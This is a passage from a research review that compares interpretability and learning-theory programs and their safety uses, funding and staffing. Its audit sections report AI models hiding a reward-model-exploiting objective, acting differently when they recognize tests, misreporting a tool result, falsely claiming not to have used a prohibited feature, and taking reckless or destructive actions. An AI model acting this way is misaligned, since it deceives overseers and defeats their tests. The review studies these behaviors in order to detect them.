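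Gao and colleagues' own weight-sparse transformers avoid some of this complexity. In the sparsest, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. For each of 20 simple coding tasks, Gao and colleagues removed as many parts of the network as they could while keeping the loss below a target. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks with the same overall loss. Deleting a circuit and keeping the rest of the network severely damaged performance.

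The circuit that closes a quotation with the right kind of mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. The main parts of this circuit have 41 connections to the whole network, so a researcher might have found it without knowing the task. The bracket-counting circuit would be much harder to find that way, because its channels have 283 connections and the explanation uses only a few of them.

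A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and to run as an ordinary model of the same ability. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that they cannot use the method to build interpretable frontier models or to explain existing ones completely. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that large parts of the computation remain unexplained even in the small sparse models.

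A less compute-intensive option is to train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal activations. Gao and colleagues changed a sparse model's representation of the quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. They suggest building such models for narrow but important behaviors, such as deception. So far, they have shown only that the translation works for simple code-completion tasks in a four-layer model.

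### Scaling laws

Scaling laws cover a much wider range of sizes than any of these methods, because they require only the final loss of each training run. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported power laws for language models, some spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. In their fit, the loss fell roughly as computation to the power −0.05, so ten times as much computation reduces the loss by about 11%, and a million times as much halves it.

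Kaplan and colleagues fitted smooth power laws to their results but wrongly concluded that developers with more computation should use most of it to train larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, also fitted power laws, and found that model size and the amount of data should grow in equal proportion. A power law can therefore hold over a huge range and still depend on how the experimenters trained each model.

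A scaling law also has no terms for components or behaviors, so it could forecast Pythia's average loss without indicating whether the model matches brackets with a stack. Infinite-width theory is similarly limited at this scale. Its rule for transferring hyperparameters helps to train large networks but doesn't explain what they have learned.

| Method | Largest networks | What it measures or explains | Main obstacle |
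|---|---|---|---|
| LLC estimation | 6.9 billion parameters | Complexity of a solution | Results depend on the sampler; true values unknown |
| Susceptibilities | 9 billion parameters | Effect of each training example on a chosen property | The user must choose the property; exact only for small changes |
| Circuit tracing | Production language models | How features lead to one answer | Works on some prompts; attention only partly explained |
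| Weight-sparse training | Tens of millions of nonzero parameters | Complete circuits for simple tasks | 100 to 1,000 times the computation |
| Scaling laws | Frontier training runs | Average loss | No information about mechanisms |

### What circuits and geometry add to each other

Circuit analysis of Pythia-1B showed that the model keeps track of a stack, which the geometry did not reveal. Interventions identified which components write the stack and which read it.

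Interventions also revealed redundancy that was not visible in the geometry of single components. At training step 32,000, removing all eight first-layer heads reduced the model's preference for the correct closer by 2.80, while the effects of removing each head separately added up to only 0.08, because the heads could stand in for one another. The sum of their Fisher traces followed the sum of their separate effects but was unrelated to the joint effect. When Ji and colleagues measured the geometry of all eight heads together, the LLC estimate was 5.8% lower than the sum of the separate estimates, which is a faint sign of overlap compared with the result of the intervention.

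The geometric measurements covered all 22,176 combinations of component and checkpoint with one procedure. They were also more uniform than ablation, whose result depends on what replaces the missing output. On one set of artificial strings, replacing the output of the first-layer heads with zero reduced the preference for the correct closer by 1.78, while replacing it with an average reduced it by 0.14. The gain Fisher needs no replacement value, but like ablation it depends on the choice of task. It also comes from ordinary statistics, so interpretability researchers could adopt it without SLT.

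The best evidence that the two programs help each other comes from a much smaller language model with 3 million parameters. Earlier work had located its induction circuit, the attention heads that continue a sequence the model has already seen, and had found a pattern in the susceptibilities that links this circuit to particular tokens in the data. The circuit formed sooner when Wang and Murfet gave some of these tokens more weight, and later or not at all when they gave them less. Designing this experiment required both knowledge of the circuit, to choose the target, and the susceptibilities, to find the data that would affect it. Because the experiment changed the data, it provides stronger evidence than a correlation across checkpoints.

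Nobody has yet used a change in the geometry of a large model's loss landscape to find a circuit that researchers didn't already know about. Until someone does, progress in interpretability raises the value of SLT more than the reverse, because researchers need known circuits to interpret SLT's measurements and find errors in them.

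## Tests of practical use against simpler methods

A method can measure something real in a language model and still be useless in practice if a simpler method, called a baseline, does the same job. Mechanistic interpretability has had the most direct comparisons with baselines, and one of its main tools did worse than a baseline in an important comparison in 2025.

### Sparse autoencoders and linear probes

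A linear probe is a simple detector that reads a model's internal activity, which at any layer is a long list of numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results, and flags the input if the total passes a threshold. To detect harmful requests, a developer collects examples of harmful and harmless requests and fits the weights to tell them apart. This requires little computation and no theory of features.

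A detector based on an SAE first converts the model's activity into features, then classifies the request using only a few of them. Google DeepMind's interpretability team expected this kind of detector to work better than an ordinary probe on unfamiliar requests. A feature that represents harmful intent should stay active when the wording changes, while an ordinary probe might rely on accidental properties of its training examples.

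In 2025 the team compared SAEs with probes on detecting harmful intent, and the SAEs did worse. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the prediction about unfamiliar data was mostly false, and that SAEs also did poorly at unlearning (removing chosen knowledge from a model). The team had spent much of 2024 improving SAEs, judging them by how accurately a given number of features could reconstruct the model's activity. Those scores improved, but nobody knew how accurate a reconstruction had to be for any particular task. After the 2025 results, the team gave SAEs lower priority.

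A probe works only if someone knows what to look for and can collect examples of it. Google DeepMind still recommends SAEs for finding things nobody thought to look for, such as features that track whether a model knows facts about a particular person. At least one frontier developer uses variants of SAEs in production, according to *Quick Paper Review*, a critique of Simon and colleagues' case for learning mechanics.

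Probes also read a model's internals, but their success shouldn't be credited to mechanistic interpretability, because they are older than that research program. Barez and colleagues trace the popularity of probes to studies of linguistic structure that began around 2015, five years before the circuits program. The value of SAEs and circuits to a funder is therefore their improvement over probes.

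### The hidden-objective audit

Also in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set up a test of discovery, the job for which SAEs look most promising. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue the hidden objective of doing whatever it believed a reward model would score highly, including exploiting the reward model's errors. First they trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 such errors. These ranged from a harmless preference for recipes that contain chocolate to a dangerous aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught Claude to act on 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so.

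Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and did not find it. The successful teams used SAEs, searches of the training data and behavioral tests, so the result shows that access matters but does not show how much the SAEs contributed.

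Later work with AI agents as auditors helped separate the two. The agents succeeded with an SAE whose training text included the invented documents and failed with one whose training text did not. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the SAE may have worked as a complicated way to search the training data. An ordinary text search takes much less compute.

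They repeated the audit with a new tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One turns the model's internal activity at a single token into a short written description, and the other estimates the activity from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activity. The trained NLAs recovered 60 to 80% of the variance in the activity.

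The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It succeeded if it discovered that the model had learned that its habits exploited documented errors in reward models. The researchers varied which tools the agent had and which training data it could search. Both the NLA and the SAE were trained on general text without the invented documents.

- With no training data to search, agents with the NLA could find the root cause, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed.
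- With all the training data, the NLA raised the success rate.
- With only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, the NLA did not help. Agents searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately.

The SAE did not reliably help in any of these settings. It revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the idea that connected them. Agents that could search only the pretraining data did better than agents that could search everything, because the latter expected the problem to come from later training and looked there first. A text search of the pretraining data was a very strong baseline.

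The NLA had some help that a real auditor would lack. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained it at a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. The output of NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned particular habits but not the reward model. The researchers also extended the grading rules to credit evidence from the model's internals, because they found that the older rules undervalued it. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of habits that agents found. Even so, this is the best controlled evidence that a tool for reading internals can beat conversation alone, and it matters most to an auditor who has the model but not its training data.

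### Pre-release assessments of Claude models

Anthropic has used interpretability on models before releasing them. In 2025, the rate of misaligned behavior on its usual alignment tests fell to 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become better at recognizing tests, and it behaved well when it recognized one.

Anthropic's researchers responded with a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that they add or subtract while the model runs. They found one for "this is a test" by comparing the model's activity on two prompts that differed in this respect. When they subtracted it, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases, which behavioral tests alone would have missed. SAEs did no better than the vector from a single pair of prompts, despite years of investment in them. Google DeepMind describes the work as an application by interpretability researchers, but not as mechanistic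 interpretability itself.

The 8% is also hard to interpret because subtracting a direction can have side effects. Some of the misbehavior may have come from these side effects rather than from the model's belief that it was unobserved. Google DeepMind calls this a core difficulty in such experiments.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began and suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They searched for such examples and found them.

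In another case, someone had rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. References to deception appeared only at the misreported answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A behavioral test would not have distinguished this from planned deception.

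They also used NLAs to check whether Opus 4.6 recognized tests without saying so. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as "aware" if the description of any of them mentioned a test. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own text. The method also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, or 4%, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. Two flags in 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%, so a rate only slightly above 5% on an evaluation is weak evidence of awareness. Experiments that should have changed the model's belief that it was being tested give better evidence. Measured awareness fell or stayed level when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, and it rose or fell as expected when they steered the model toward or away from the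 idea of a test.

Simpler methods might have detected the model's awareness of being tested as well as the NLA did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention using a linear probe and asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from a test. On one evaluation, where the model could blackmail an engineer, reading the model's text revealed this awareness more often than the NLA did. NLA descriptions often contain false details, so the researchers look for themes that recur across several tokens and confirm them by other means.

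Interpretability has remained part of these assessments as the models have improved. In training transcripts of Claude Mythos Preview, the model used a programming feature that its instructions prohibited, then set a variable stating that it had not. The NLA descriptions referred to misleading a grader. In June 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions for a user, and that interpretability analyses indicated it knew these were transgressions. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card for the November model, whose alignment assessment includes white-box analysis, an automated behavioral audit and outside testing.

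Overall verdicts on alignment have relied more on behavior than on interpretability. In July 2026, Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model on the basis of an automated behavioral audit. In September, it raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Interpretability has helped with safety on frontier models by finding causes of behavior and exposing weak tests. But most of the evidence consists of cases the developer selected, with no count of how often the same methods misled investigators or found nothing.

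### Maximal-update parameterization

The best-known application of infinite-width theory is maximal-update parameterization, or μP, a set of rules for choosing the learning rate and other settings on a small network and reusing them on a large one. The learning rate controls the size of each training step and has to be close to its best value. Developers can't afford to find that value by training a huge model dozens of times, so μP saves them money by letting them search on a small one.

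The main rule is to make the learning rate for hidden layers inversely proportional to their width, n. Each neuron in a hidden layer adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight. Adam, the usual training method for language models, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. If these changes all push the sum in the same direction, the sum changes by about n times the learning rate. Dividing the learning rate by n keeps this change the same at every width. Going from a width of 256 to 4,096 therefore means dividing the rate for hidden layers by 16.

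The embedding layer's learning rate should stay the same as width grows, because the layer looks up a stored list of numbers for each token and doesn't add anything up across the width. Similar arguments determine the size of the starting weights and attention scores. Once every layer changes by an amount that doesn't depend on width, the best base learning rate stays roughly constant, so a developer can find it on the small network.

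Greg Yang and Edward Hu derived μP while studying how infinitely wide networks learn features, the regime where mean-field limits apply. In 2021, they and their colleagues tuned a network with 40 million parameters and transferred the settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The resulting model outperformed the published model of that size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model once.

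Researchers disagree about how much credit the theory deserves. *Quick Paper Review* treats rules of this kind as the notable exception to the field's lack of practical results, but argues that researchers can also find them by experiment or derive them from toy models. It also reports hearing from deep learning engineers that academic theories of this kind have not been useful in practice for large language models. This evidence is second-hand, but there may be no better public evidence because frontier developers publish little about their training methods. By contrast, *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes transfer with μP as widely adopted.

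The theory's assumptions fail in practice, as Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) note in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*. The derivation lets width grow while the number of training steps stays fixed, but in real runs the number of steps far exceeds the network's width. It also assumes that weight changes align fully with the activations they act on, which never quite happens, and that the amount of data stays fixed, though developers usually increase it with model size.

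To find out why μP works anyway, Kalra and Barkeshli tested all 16 combinations of the four ways it differs from standard practice for transformers. Almost all the benefit came from the embedding layer. The standard setup divides every layer's learning rate by the width, so in the example above the larger network's embedding layer would learn 16 times too slowly. This made training unstable. Correcting that rate alone made the standard setup transfer about as well as μP.

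This result supports the critics, because the observation that an embedding is a lookup is enough to justify the correction. But μP already included the correction before anyone had isolated its importance, and Yang and Hu had reached μP through the infinite-width limit. μP was in use long before there was a formal proof that learning rates transfer under it. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) covers linear networks, and *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) describes the proof for linear networks as the first of its kind.

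An engineer can also choose a learning rate without theory, by fitting a curve to results from smaller models. Zhou and colleagues trained models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters at seven learning rates, found the best rate for each size and amount of data, and fitted a power law. In their fit, doubling the model's size lowers the best rate by about 14%, and doubling the data lowers it by about 22%. They then trained models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, once with the fitted rate and once with settings transferred by μP from a 2-billion-parameter model. At both sizes, the fitted rate gave better scores on English and Chinese knowledge tests.

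This is the most demanding published comparison of the two approaches, but it doesn't test μP's central claim about width on its own. The transfer also relied on newer rules for longer training and, for the largest model, on rules for depth. A mistake in any of these could explain the worse result. Zhou and colleagues also found no benefit from tuning the embedding layer separately, which is hard to reconcile with Kalra and Barkeshli's result. The two groups used different kinds of transformer, and Zhou and colleagues may have searched too narrow a range of sizes for the problem to appear.

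Outside language models, *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) describes using μP for networks that approximate physics calculations. μP worked across changes in width, depth and learning-rate schedule, but became clearly unstable for the largest networks. Overall, μP beats tuning at full size, and may or may not beat a carefully fitted curve. Its benefit is cheaper training, which does little for safety directly and could bring dangerous systems sooner.

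### Dividing compute between model size and data

The empirical science of training has had the largest documented effect on how developers spend money. Training a language model takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so with a fixed budget, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. Scaling laws predict the loss for each combination of N and D, which lets a developer choose the best one before the expensive run.

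In 2020, OpenAI used the first of these laws to design GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. According to that law, a developer with 100 times as much computation should make the model about 30 times larger and use about 3 times as much data. According to the later law from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, the developer should increase both by a factor of 10.

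Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind tested the new recommendation by training a model, Chinchilla, with about the same computation as an existing model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, compared with Gopher's 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on a broad test of knowledge, more than 7 points above Gopher, and needed about a quarter of the computation per token to run.

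The losing baseline here was an earlier result from the same research program. An incorrect scaling law guided very expensive training runs for two years until better experiments corrected it, which required no new theory. More recently, the same approach produced Zhou and colleagues' fitted learning rates, which beat a rule derived from theory. Both results are used to improve performance.

### Patterning

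Patterning is SLT's main attempt at a practical method. It reverses the usual direction of interpretability, by starting with a desired internal structure and working out which training data would produce it. If dh is a list of small changes to the weights of the training examples and χ is the table of their susceptibilities, the predicted change in the chosen properties of the network is

dμ = χ dh

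Wang and Murfet solve this in reverse to find the smallest change in the data that should have the desired effect. In the bracket task, the two properties are the LLCs at the Nested and Equal-Count solutions. In the simplest case, the method weights each string by the difference between its effects on the two LLCs. If extra weight on a string raises the LLC by 3 at Equal-Count and by 1 at Nested, the difference is 2, and a developer who wants Nested should use more strings like it.

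The bracket networks had three layers with four attention heads each. Steering toward Equal-Count worked in every network, but steering toward Nested only partly worked. The second result matters more if Nested is the intended rule. When Wang and Murfet steered toward Nested, the LLCs moved in an unexpected way. They suggest this happened because the equation holds for tiny changes in the data and they had made large ones.

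A developer with access to the withheld strings could add them to the training data with the correct labels. Patterning doesn't need them, since it used only strings that both rules classify the same way. That would help when nobody can write down or label the situations where an aligned and a misaligned model would differ. But Wang and Murfet chose which strings to train on by measuring 30 trained networks that ranged from one rule to the other. For a frontier model, a developer would need examples of both the good and the bad solution, and a way to tell which was which.

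Wang and Murfet's other experiment was on the induction circuit of a language model with 3 million parameters. They gave the tokens most closely linked to the circuit 0, 1, 2 or 4 times their normal weight, and trained four models at each setting. The circuit almost entirely failed to form at a weight of 0, and models trained at 4 times the normal weight often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two.

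Both experiments compared patterning with training on the original data, a weak baseline. Someone who knows what an induction circuit does could find relevant tokens by searching for repeated phrases, without computing susceptibilities. A better test would compare patterning with that search and with influence functions, using the same amount of compute for each.

The reward-model experiment is closer to practice, because developers use such models in training. It reduced a known bias in a model with 9 billion parameters, but it also damaged the model's judgment of some safe requests. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) proposes extending patterning to agents that learn by trial and error, by adapting their training environments to encourage desirable behavior. Patterning is still a research method, and developers are far from using it to decide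 what a frontier model learns.

### Time from idea to use

The dates in the table depend on what counts as the first idea and the first use. SLT has no deployed use in deep learning, so the table lists its most practical experiment instead.

| Program | From first idea to first use | Baseline beaten | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability | 5 years: circuits program (2020) to the Claude Sonnet 4.5 assessment (2025), which used a simple steering vector | Behavioral tests alone | Safety |
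| Infinite-width and dynamical theories | About 1 year from μP (2020) to its use on a large model (2021); over 25 years from the first work on infinite width | Tuning at full size, but not a fitted curve in the largest comparison | Performance |
| Empirical science of training | 3 years: early power laws (2017) to GPT-3 (2020) | Earlier rules for choosing model size | Performance |
| SLT | No deployed use yet; 3 years from LLC estimates in neural networks (2023) to patterning (2026) | Training on unmodified data, in experiments | Safety |

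SLT is older than its row in the table suggests. Watanabe published its first results around 1999, and in 2010 he used it to derive the widely applicable information criterion, which statisticians use to compare Bayesian models. This use in ordinary statistics is evidence that the mathematics is sound and can lead to practical tools, but it gives little evidence about whether those tools will work on a transformer trained by SGD.

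Whether the lack of applications counts against a young theory depends on how soon a successful theory would have produced one. Suppose that a theory has a 20% chance of ever being useful, and that a useless theory never produces an application. If useful theories have a 30% chance of producing one in their first three years, then three years without one lowers the 20% to about 15%. If they have a 90% chance, it falls to about 2%. (The numbers are invented.)

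Two of the programs in the table had uses within three years, but they are weak evidence for the higher figure because both uses were for performance. A developer can measure performance by the loss, and it profits from any improvement. Safety uses are harder to test. Google DeepMind points out that earlier models did not show behaviors such as recognizing tests or gaming rewards, so for years there was little to use a safety tool on. Mechanistic interpretability is a fairer comparison for SLT, and by that standard SLT is not late. In 2023, three years after the circuits program began, its researchers were still extracting features from a one-layer model, and its first pre-release use came two years later.

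A research program's youth can excuse a lack of practical uses only for so long. Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics to have broad impact once it matures. In the discussion below *Quick Paper Review*, one commenter argued that the theory is already impressive, and that its failure to connect with frontier models suggests researchers should look for the missing explanation in the data. The reviewer answered that deep learning theory already had sophisticated mathematics and few uses in 2016, so ten more years of the same should not count further in its favor. This argument applies more strongly to deep learning theory as a whole than to LLC estimation, which is much younger.

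A failed test is stronger evidence against a method than the absence of an application. SAEs were predicted to have a specific advantage over probes, and the prediction was wrong. A comparable test for SLT would choose training data for a known problem using patterning, influence functions and a simple search, and see which produces the best model with the same amount of compute. If patterning clearly lost, that would lower the estimated value of SLT's practical tools much more than another year without a deployed use.

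## Money, staff and skills: what funders and researchers have chosen

Funders and researchers have had to choose among the four programs before decisive tests were available. Their choices are visible in budgets, job advertisements and staff estimates. SLT's record as a safety program is short but unusually well documented, because most of the work has involved one small nonprofit.

### Timaeus, 2023 to 2026

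Timaeus began in October 2023 with four people and $145,000. It set out to apply SLT to AI safety, in close collaboration with Murfet's group at the University of Melbourne. By early 2025, it had eight staff and about $2.5 million for the year, and expected to have up to 12 staff soon.

In 2024, Timaeus asked donors on the funding site Manifund for $670,000 to spend over eight months, in a proposal titled *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*. About $500,000 was for researchers and other staff, and only $55,000 was for computation. Timaeus received $80,680, or 12% of the request. Other grants, including some from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), kept the organization running.

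The request listed four projects, and Hoogland reported in August 2026 what had become of them:

- The first was a safety test based on a model's internals as well as its behavior. It grew into a study of whether SLT can tell memorized answers from real ability. Timaeus never published that study, but some of its ideas went into the compression experiments on Pythia.
- The second was a detector for backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a particular input sets off. Timaeus did not build it. Someone else independently completed a similar project, using a measurement closely related to the LLC.
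- The third was about simplicity and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. It led to *You Are What You Eat* and to patterning.
- The fourth was about jailbreaks that fill a long prompt with examples of bad behavior. Timaeus dropped it.

The program is hard to judge by these results because donors paid for so little of the plan. The backdoor detector shows how total and marginal value can differ. The idea worked, which adds to SLT's total value, but it worked without Timaeus, so more money for Timaeus might only have produced the result sooner.

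Timaeus's published goals for 2025 are better evidence about timing. Timaeus aimed to demonstrate safety improvements on current frontier models within 6 to 12 months, to apply its methods to models with tens of billions of parameters, and to develop new ways of discovering circuits that year. Published work has fallen short of all three goals. The largest model on which researchers have measured susceptibilities has 9 billion parameters, the reward-model experiment appeared in 2026, and nobody has used the loss geometry of a large model to find an unknown circuit. If SLT becomes useful, it will probably do so somewhat later than its researchers forecast.

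### Resolution and its $160 million grant

In June 2026, Timaeus merged with members of AISI's alignment team to form a nonprofit, which launched as Sequent (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*). Two weeks later the founders renamed it Resolution because a formal verification startup was already called Sequent (Irving, *We're changing our name*).

Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, leads the research at Resolution. Murfet and Hoogland are also among its founders. At launch, Resolution planned to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million.

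Resolution soon got more than that from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. It announced a grant of $160 million. The base amount is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computation the work needs. Confirmation came six weeks after the first conversation. Coefficient Giving is the only funder for now, and Resolution will pass a small part of the base amount on to other groups.

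The grant is 64 times Timaeus's 2025 budget, but SLT is only part of one of the five areas of interest listed in Resolution's launch announcement. That area, learning theory, also includes other theories of deep learning and computational mechanics, a way of describing how a system predicts what comes next. The other four areas are scalable oversight, heuristic arguments, game theory and personas. Irving gave 80,000 Hours a slightly different list of six initial areas: learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, personas, agent foundations and philosophy.

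In its announcements, Resolution does not say how it will divide the money among these areas, so we can only guess SLT's share. If Resolution splits the base equally among Irving's six areas, learning theory spends half its share on SLT, and the money lasts three years, SLT would get $3 million a year, hardly more than Timaeus had for 2025. If the whole $160 million arrives and learning theory spends its entire share on SLT, SLT would get about $9 million a year. Equal shares are only an assumption, but SLT's budget has probably grown much less than the size of the grant suggests.

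Resolution's hiring confirms that its portfolio is broad. It employs SLT's main advocates in AI safety, but it has also advertised for a philosophy researcher and formed a team to work on the theory of minds and agents. Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* introduces the five members. One of them, Kaarel Hänni, is one of the theory's better-informed critics and argued with Murfet about whether SLT's leading terms matter at realistic amounts of data.

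### Why Resolution chose a portfolio

Resolution gives three reasons for its design that bear on SLT. The first is that its founders know of no approach that is highly likely to succeed alone, so they want several bets, any one of which, if it succeeded, would give people more confidence in a system before training it. If five independent bets each had a 10% chance of success (an invented figure), there would be a 41% chance that at least one succeeded. The real bets are not independent, since all of them could fail if superintelligence arrives too soon. Murfet and Hoogland, who know SLT's prospects as well as anyone, joined this portfolio instead of raising money for SLT alone.

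That choice has other explanations too. Resolution argues that a large organization is easier for donors to fund and can share the cost of the security that AI companies may require before giving outsiders access to their best models.

The second reason is that AI agents can produce far more experiments and proposed results than people can check, so researchers need ways to discard the bad ones. In Resolution's words, "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". Irving told 80,000 Hours that a proof gives an AI system a clear target because it is either valid or not. He also said that the large AI companies do hardly any theory.

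In the bracket task, for example, an AI agent could propose thousands of changes to the training data that might make networks learn Nested. Testing each change would require training many networks. With a reliable theory of how data affect the LLC, a filter could reject most of the proposals before any training. The theory is not reliable enough yet. When Wang and Murfet changed the data to steer networks toward Nested, the new data helped, but the LLCs did not move as predicted. A filter based on the same calculation would have accepted useful data because of a wrong prediction, and might accept harmful data in another case.

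Resolution's third reason is that SLT is incomplete without other work. SLT may identify the "knobs" of training, or when and where to intervene to influence a model's behavior, but it doesn't determine what that behavior should be. Resolution expects that to come from scalable oversight, a family of methods in which AI systems help people judge work that is too difficult to judge alone. Deciding which behavior to reward is easy in the bracket task, where anyone can choose Nested as the right rule and label strings accordingly, but it is a large part of the problem when people supervise the plans of a system more capable than they are.

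Scalable oversight needs learning theory in return. In debate, one of its main methods, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a judge picks the winner. A proof that honest debaters win in the long run is useless if ordinary training never reaches that outcome. SLT and other theories of training might help show which outcomes training can reach.

This makes SLT's value depend partly on another program. If the knobs are useful only to someone who also has the settings, full success requires both, which is less likely than either alone. Resolution emphasizes the more hopeful possibility that partial success in one area can fill a gap left by another.

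Resolution's founders hope to prove asymptotic results under assumptions about training, then bring real training closer to those assumptions. They do not aim to prove safety guarantees for neural networks, and they are not confident that automated research will work in time. Gillen is more pessimistic, and expects most AI safety work, including agent foundations, to be of little use if superintelligence comes soon.

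### Staff in AI safety research

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (Arb Research, 2025) gives the broadest estimates of staff. It uses full-time equivalents, so two half-time researchers count as one.

| Area | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering of circuits | 100–200 |
| Sparse coding, including SAEs | 50–100 |
| Monitoring concepts inside models | 50–100 |
| Activation engineering, including steering vectors | 20–100 |
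| Data attribution | 30–60 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 |
| Other interpretability | 30–60 |
| Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability | 10–50 |
| Representation structure and geometry | 10–50 |

Circuits and sparse coding together have between 150 and 300 people, 3 to 30 times as many as developmental interpretability. The range is wide because the estimates are rough. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information, and says its reviewers are non-specialists in almost all the areas.

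The rows also overlap, so adding them up would count some people more than once. The rows for pragmatic interpretability and other interpretability list the same example researchers and give the same estimate. SLT work is spread across several rows. About half of the papers listed under developmental interpretability use SLT, while others study training without it. SLT work on susceptibilities appears under reverse engineering, and Hoogland and Murfet are also named under data attribution. Timaeus alone had 8–12 people in 2025, so the number working on SLT for safety was probably near the bottom of the 10–50 range.

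Arb Research lists dedicated interpretability teams at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It puts safety staff at under 5% of employees at each of the five large companies it compares, but a small fraction of a large company can still outnumber a nonprofit's staff. These teams also have access to their companies' own models, which outsiders can't easily get. Anthropic's researchers traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku and used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An equally talented team elsewhere could not have done either without Anthropic's help.

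### Other funders' choices

Mechanistic interpretability also attracts commercial investment. Goodfire, which develops tools for understanding and editing AI models, raised $50 million from investors including Anthropic less than a year after its founding (*Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*). In February 2026 it announced another $150 million, at a valuation of $1.25 billion (*Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*). The two rounds together exceed Resolution's entire grant. They are evidence that investors expect customers to pay for interpretability, but not that investors expect it to make powerful AI safe. A tool that helps a company fix its product can be profitable even if it would miss a deceptive model.

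According to Arb Research, nearly everyone funds sparse coding, including frontier developers and philanthropists. It lists only three funders for developmental interpretability, all charitable: Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and EA Funds. A program with so few funders can shrink quickly if one withdraws, regardless of the program's results.

Other money goes to theory outside these categories. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, a fund that AISI created for independent researchers. The fund has more than £27 million and usually gives £50,000 to £1 million per project, in fields that include complexity theory, game theory and cryptography. OpenAI's stated reason, similar to Resolution's, is that today's main methods may stop working as AI advances, so someone should pay for ideas that do not depend on them.

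Infinite-width and dynamical theories get more of their support from ordinary academic science. The Simons Foundation, which supports mathematics and physics, funds a collaboration on the physics of learning. This support does not appear in counts of AI safety staff, so a safety funder who looked only at those counts would underestimate the field's size.

The empirical science of training has the strongest commercial backing, because AI companies need it to plan their largest training runs. OpenAI and DeepMind funded the early research on scaling laws, and both used the results in their models. A charitable donor would probably make little difference by funding general work on scaling laws, but might make more by funding research that companies have less reason to do, such as how training settings affect which rule a network learns.

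### Skills and supervisors

The four programs need different combinations of mathematics and engineering. The table below is a judgment based on the work described so far. All four also need people who can tell which difficult questions are promising.

| Program | Mathematics | Engineering | Likely bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLT | Algebraic geometry, Bayesian statistics and statistical physics for theory; much less for experiments | Sampling from the posterior of large models | People who understand both the proofs and real training |
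| Mechanistic interpretability | Linear algebra and statistics | Training SAEs and similar tools; interventions on model internals | Access to frontier models; reliable tests of an explanation |
| Infinite-width and dynamical theories | Probability, differential equations and statistical physics | Usually small or medium-sized experiments | Simplifications that remain accurate in real networks |
| Empirical science of training | Statistics | Many large, carefully controlled training runs | Computation |

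SLT has a reputation as a hard field to enter. The introductory page *Singular Learning Theory* names the three mathematical fields in the table and refers readers to two textbooks by Watanabe.

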